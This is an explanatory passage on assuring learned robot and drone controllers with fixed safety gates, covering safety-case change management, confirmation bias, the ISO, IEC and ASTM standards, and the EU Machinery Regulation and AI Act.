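For each indicator, the operator should decide in advance what value will stop the expansion and who has the authority to stop it. Because the whole fleet runs the same gate, one confirmed case of the gate admitting a forbidden action is a reason to stop every robot. By design, SACE leaves safety management after release to other methods, so a developer who follows only SACE must still write this part of the plan.

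### Which changes reopen the case

Although replacing the agent leaves the risk limit of Wan and colleagues unchanged, other changes can invalidate the safety case.

| Change | What the operator has to check again |
|---|---|
| New driving policy behind the same gate | How often it triggers the fallback, and whether it takes the robot to new places |
| Retrained person detector in the gate | The argument for the detector, and the limits on sensor error |
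| New computer or compiler for the gate | Code tests, timing and fault injection |
| Heavier loads or different tyres | Braking tests and the stopping-distance model |
| An additional safety rule | Whether the gate can always satisfy all the rules together |
| A connection for remote maintenance | The no-bypass claim |
| School visits to the warehouse | Hazards, rules and operating domain |

Some of these changes don't look like engineering decisions. A purchasing manager may choose the tyres, and a public-relations team may invite the school. The operator therefore needs a procedure for referring such decisions to someone who knows the safety case. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* lists missing or ignored procedures for managing change among the signs of a poor safety culture.

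A gate that learns in service is harder to assure because it changes without anyone deciding to change it. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) warns that adaptive systems with safety functions would be very difficult to certify until engineers better understand how to assure them. It discusses using traditionally built safety monitors to limit the system's behaviour. For the warehouse robot, it is sensible to let the agent learn but keep the gate fixed between reviewed releases.

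### The problem of confirmation bias

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The fleet had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, reports that the safety case took nearly four years, cost over £400,000 and missed the key dangers. It adds that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

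Haddon-Cave blamed a culture of "paper safety", in which documents replace attention to real dangers. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) proposes renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" to remind their authors that the job is to find and manage risks.

Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, objects to safety cases more generally. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) questions their use by regulators. In a later mailing-list discussion, Leveson (2014) argued that people trying to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and that reviewers have the same bias. She also doubts that regulators can have the expertise to judge a different argument for every system. On this view, detailed rules based on past accidents work better, because a company that must follow a set process cannot choose which evidence to present.

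Some defenders of safety cases accept part of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who also worked on SACE, reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. But they regard confirmation bias as a credible risk. The consultant Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that mature safety-case regimes already deal with most of the problems Leveson raises. Another contributor to the 2014 discussion concluded that safety cases increase the need for adversarial review. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

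Leveson's alternative works best where there is a long record of similar machines. Gated learning agents have no such record, and the existing rules were not written with them in mind, so Rowanhill and colleagues needed an argument. Prescribed processes can also hide bias, because someone still has to decide which tests satisfy them. Boeing, for example, chose to leave the other alarms out of its MCAS simulator tests.

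The most practical remedy is to give a separate team the job of defeating the safety case. For the warehouse robot, that team would start from the last column of the table of claims and look for a maintenance tool that turns the wheels, a floor where the brakes are too weak, and an accident in which the robot obeys every rule. The operator should write down what result would defeat each claim before running the tests, because a disappointing result is easy to explain away. The team also needs the authority to delay the release and a manager who isn't responsible for the delivery schedule.

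## What do standards and laws require before deployment?

A manufacturer writes its own safety case but cannot choose all the requirements the case must meet. Some come from laws, such as the European Union's rules on machinery. Others come from technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires them. Most of these requirements apply to the parts that protect people, so they can allow an unverified agent behind a conventional gate. The requirements are much less settled when the gate itself uses machine learning.

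### Integrity levels and performance levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related controls of machinery, defines five performance levels, from a to e. Both assign a level to each safety function, such as stopping the robot before it reaches a person, rather than to a whole machine. For functions that a machine needs often or continuously, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect anyone.

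| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 | Time between failures in 1,000 robots running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – | a | 10 hours to 4 days |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | b | 4 to 14 days |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | c | 2 to 6 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | d | 6 weeks to 14 months |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | e | 14 months to 11 years |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | – | 11 to 114 years |

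Engineers determine the performance level a function needs by considering how badly a person could be hurt, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could avoid it. A collision with the warehouse robot could cause permanent injury, and people are often in the aisles. For these conditions, ISO 13849's chart gives level d if people could get out of the way and level e if they would have almost no chance to do so.

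The level applies to the whole function because a person is protected only if every part works. Suppose the robot's laser scanner fails dangerously 4 times in 10 million hours, the gate's computer twice and the brakes 3 times. The total is 9 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, just inside the range for level d. If cheaper brakes fail 5 times instead of 3, the total rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and the function drops to level c, although each part on its own is still within the range for d.

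The agent is not part of this chain, so it needs no level as long as it cannot interfere with the gate. *ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes AI that is isolated so that it cannot affect a safety function from AI that affects one indirectly, for example by making the machine need it more often. A driving policy that keeps triggering emergency stops belongs in the second group.

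The hourly rates mainly describe hardware failures. Software does not wear out and fail at a steady rate, so IEC 61508 instead prescribes development and checking methods that become stricter at higher levels. Neither approach deals well with a neural network that overlooks a worker in dark clothing while the hardware works correctly. A computer that meets level d can therefore run a person detector that misses too many people.

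### Factory robots and humanoids

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Its 2011 edition set performance level d as the default for most safety functions. The 2025 revision, which replaced it, specifies what individual functions require, adds cybersecurity requirements, and incorporates ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for robots that work beside people.

One method in that specification is already a conventional gate, because it requires the robot to slow down or stop before a person comes closer than a protective distance. The distance is calculated the same way whatever program chose the robot's movement. Suppose an arm moves towards someone at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s². It travels 0.15 metres before braking and 0.56 metres while braking. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.36 metres in the same time. With 0.1 metres for sensor error, the protective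 distance is about 2.2 metres, plus an allowance for how far a hand could reach past the sensor before the sensor reacts.

ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, according to BSI, the British standards body. Driverless industrial trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4, which probably covers the warehouse robot. ISO is also drafting a standard for other industrial mobile robots.

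Neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 3691-4 covers a humanoid that has to balance. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill that gap. It applies to robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not apply to a humanoid in a family home. A separate second part will deal with how companies install and use the robots. The text of ISO 25785-1 is still a committee draft, and several stages of review remain.

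In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported on a guide that had examined five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots and found that none had been published. The German standards body DIN began a project in March 2026, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, to prepare ISO 25785-1 as a European standard too. China may move faster. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that the country's industry ministry announced a consultation on 2 December 2026 on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including one for mechanical safety and one for electrical safety. The Chinese plans are proposals to write standards, so they give manufacturers nothing to comply with yet.

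### An aviation standard written for gates

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) directly covers runtime assurance. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones, but designers may also apply it to parts of crewed aircraft. The agent can be any component that lacks the usual aerospace evidence, including a neural network, a car part or a program whose source code is unavailable. All other components must have that evidence.

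| ASTM's name | Role here | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Agent | None comparable to those below |
| Input manager | Gate | Screen out invalid data, check that measurements are consistent with each other, and report their accuracy and delay |
| Safety monitor | Gate | Check the aircraft continuously, detect that it is about to leave its safe state, and select one source of commands |
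| Switch | Gate | Accept selections only from the monitor, and always pass on exactly one source |
| Recovery function | Fallback | Use only assured data, be ready when selected, and keep the aircraft within its bounds |

The designer sets two boundaries. The aircraft must never cross the outer one, and if it does, the gate has failed. The fallback takes over when the aircraft reaches the inner one. The space between them must leave room for the whole recovery, including the time to detect the problem and switch to the fallback. If a drone flies at 20 m/s, takes half a second to switch and needs 40 metres to turn back, the inner boundary must lie at least 50 metres inside the outer one.

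The designer must also work out where the gate provides protection. Write M₁, M₂ and so on for the sets of conditions in which each monitor works, and R₁, R₂ and so on for those in which each fallback works. Then

coverage = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …).

The aircraft may use the system only where at least one monitor and at least one fallback work. Suppose a drone's monitor works up to 100 metres, its parachute needs at least 30 metres of height, and its automatic landing relies on a sensor with a range of 10 metres. The drone is covered below 10 metres and between 30 and 100 metres, but it has no working fallback while it climbs from 10 to 30 metres. The designer could fit a longer-range landing sensor or keep the drone below 10 metres. This rule is only a first check, because the monitor also has to select a fallback that works at the drone's current position.

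Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped write the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* how strict the evidence for the gate has to be. One of them works for the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The designer first determines the assurance level that the agent's job would normally require. If a failure could be catastrophic, that is level A, the highest. The gate and fallback must then meet level A, but the agent need not. This moves the burden of proof to parts that engineers can verify, although the danger remains.

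One of their examples is an autopilot for small aircraft that keeps learning in flight. A gate hands control to a conventional fallback if the autopilot attempts something unsafe, and the pilot can also switch the autopilot off or take the controls. In another example, from the German Aerospace Center, the gate ends a cargo drone's flight if the drone leaves its permitted area. Because the drone flies only over unpopulated land, it poses little risk to people on the ground and needs a lower level of assurance.

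ASTM wants developers to be able to upgrade the agent after certification with as few changes to the approval as possible, which is close to the original reason for using gates. But it also advises designers not to use a gate to make up for a badly designed agent, and to set an acceptable rate of false alarms. The requirement for exactly one source of commands fits a gate that switches between sources better than one that corrects the agent's commands. To use a barrier filter, designers would probably have to treat it as the fallback and assure it as one.

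ASTM still lists the 2021 edition as active. An aviation authority still has to accept the safety argument for each aircraft before it can fly, even if the aircraft follows the standard.

### What the aviation regulators accept

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Engineers can assess learned AI before release, but learning AI needs assurance throughout its life. The FAA plans to introduce AI gradually, starting with low-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan, so it doesn't give manufacturers a ready-made way to certify a neural network.

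The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later guidance. Developers have to justify the training data, the training process and the finished model. Where they cannot fully explain the model's behaviour, they can reduce the remaining risk by monitoring its output and switching to a traditional backup. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

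The EASA guidance does not cover systems that learn in service, so it would not apply to the self-improving autopilot in the ASTM example. By ASTM's reasoning, a gate could make even that autopilot acceptable, because the gate stays fixed while the agent changes. I think this reasoning is sound if the gate covers every serious hazard, but that is very hard to achieve for an airliner. For example, a gate that prevents collisions and stalls doesn't stop an autopilot from wasting fuel until the aircraft can no longer reach an airport.

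### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers the warehouse robot and factory humanoids, but not cars or aircraft that come under their own EU rules. Several of its requirements correspond closely to parts of a gated design:

- A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. A gate can enforce the movement space. The task is harder, for the reasons that make rules about meaning hard.
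- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules, even while it is learning, if the change could create a hazard. This favours a gate that stays fixed while the agent learns.
- Connecting another device must not create a hazard, and the manufacturer must protect critical software against tampering. Both support the no-bypass rule.
- Releasing an emergency stop must only permit a restart, not cause one. In other words, the stop must latch.

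The Regulation also affects weekly updates to the driving policy. A "substantial modification" is a change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that calls for new protective measures. Whoever makes one takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. If the manufacturer planned for new policies from the start and the gate still covers every hazard they create, an update should not count as a substantial modification. An update could well qualify, though, if the new policy takes the robot up a ramp where it might tip over.

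For most machines, manufacturers assess compliance themselves. Annex I lists the exceptions in two parts. For Part A, an independent assessor, called a notified body, must always be involved. The European Parliament's summary of the six categories in Part A includes safety components and built-in systems that use machine learning to ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Part B includes both logic units that carry out safety functions and devices that detect people. For Part B, manufacturers may declare compliance themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, according to draft minutes of the EU's Machinery Expert Group (2026). Harmonised standards are those the EU has recognised as a way to show compliance.

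For the warehouse robot, these rules lead to different routes depending on where the machine learning is.

| Design | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Learned driving policy behind a conventional gate built into the robot | The manufacturer, since neither part lists mobile robots |
| Conventional person detector sold as a separate safety device | The manufacturer if harmonised standards cover everything, otherwise a notified body |
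| Person detector in the gate that goes on learning in service | A notified body |
| Person detector in the gate that developers train once and then freeze | Disputed |

### Does a frozen network evolve?

The last row depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which is not in the Regulation's list of definitions. Intertek (2025), a company that sells testing and certification services, argues that the term covers models that stop learning before release. It reasons that training is itself a form of evolution and that the resulting unpredictable behaviour appears when the machine is in use. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* adds that whether a system counts as self-evolving depends on what it is capable of. Intertek would gain business if regulators agreed, but the argument has some support in the Regulation. One reason for putting a category in Part A is uncertainty about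 how to assess the risks of a new technology, and that uncertainty also applies to models that stop learning before release.

The narrower reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, so it does not evolve. The Regulation also refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to the "intended evolution" of its behaviour over its life, which fit a system that changes after sale. The legislative history could support either reading. The original proposal listed all safety software, including AI systems, and the final text is narrower, but lawmakers may only have wanted to exclude ordinary programs.

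Until this is settled, a manufacturer with a learned detector would be wise to involve a notified body, because a wrong guess could force it to withdraw robots already on sale. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, includes a sheet on these two categories. The European Commission planned to publish its guide to the Regulation in the last quarter of 2026, according to IBF Solutions, a company that sells machine-safety software. Draft chapters of the guide came out in October.

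### The AI Act and the gap until 2028

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Under the same law, the AI Act's high-risk duties will no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reproduces the new text. Until the EU adopts AI standards specifically for machinery, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act to show compliance. EUROGIP, a French workplace-safety body, says in *Machinery Regulation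 2023/1230* that manufacturers should in principle no longer need two separate assessments. Similarly, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, while the existing authorities continue to certify aircraft.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, trade-union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers' protections uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI emergency braking fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that standards cannot replace protections that the law does not guarantee.

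The Machinery Regulation partly covers this example. From January 2027, machines with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record data on the decisions of their safety software, and the manufacturer must ensure the data is kept for a year. But the records are only for showing compliance to national authorities on request, so the driver or a safety representative would have no automatic right to them. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen networks, many AI braking systems would not have to keep these records.

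The Digital Omnibus also redefined "safety component", which affects whether the agent counts as one. AI that serves only convenience or performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger people. If a driving policy meant to deliver goods quickly failed without a gate, the vehicle could run someone over. With a working gate, the failure would only delay a delivery. The definition leaves open which case applies. ASTM's method offers a sensible answer, which is to assess the danger without the gate and then require the gate to meet the corresponding level.

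### Should a gate be allowed to learn?

The case for allowing a learned gate is that it may protect people better than a conventional one. Many laser scanners scan only a thin horizontal slice of the aisle near the floor, so they can miss a person leaning out from a shelf or a load that sticks out at head height. A camera with a neural network might detect both. For a humanoid with dozens of joints, a learned filter may be the only kind that runs fast enough. If the rules make learned gates too hard to approve, manufacturers may keep using older sensors, and people could be hurt in accidents that a network would have prevented.

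The main argument against a learned gate is that its safety is hard to demonstrate. The usual checks on safety software don't suit a neural network. Showing by testing alone that the network fails to detect people rarely enough for performance level d would take three million hours without a miss, and the count would restart after each retraining. A learned gate may also fail in the same situations as a learned agent.

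A design that uses both kinds of sensor avoids much of this conflict. The conventional scanner guarantees the emergency stop, and the learned detector can only make the robot slow down earlier or keep further away. If the detector misses a person, the scanner still protects them as it would have without the detector. The design assumes that extra braking is always safe, which is true of a wheeled robot on a level floor but not of a humanoid in mid-step.

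Even this design may need assessment by a notified body. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a risk-reduction measure and whose failure could increase the risk. This definition arguably covers an extra detector, even if the manufacturer's risk calculation doesn't rely on it. A manufacturer could then avoid the independent assessment by leaving the detector out, which would make the robot more dangerous to work beside. The Commission could remove that incentive by stating in its guide that a learned component which can only add restrictions does not trigger the Part A procedure, as long as the conventional gate meets the required level without it.
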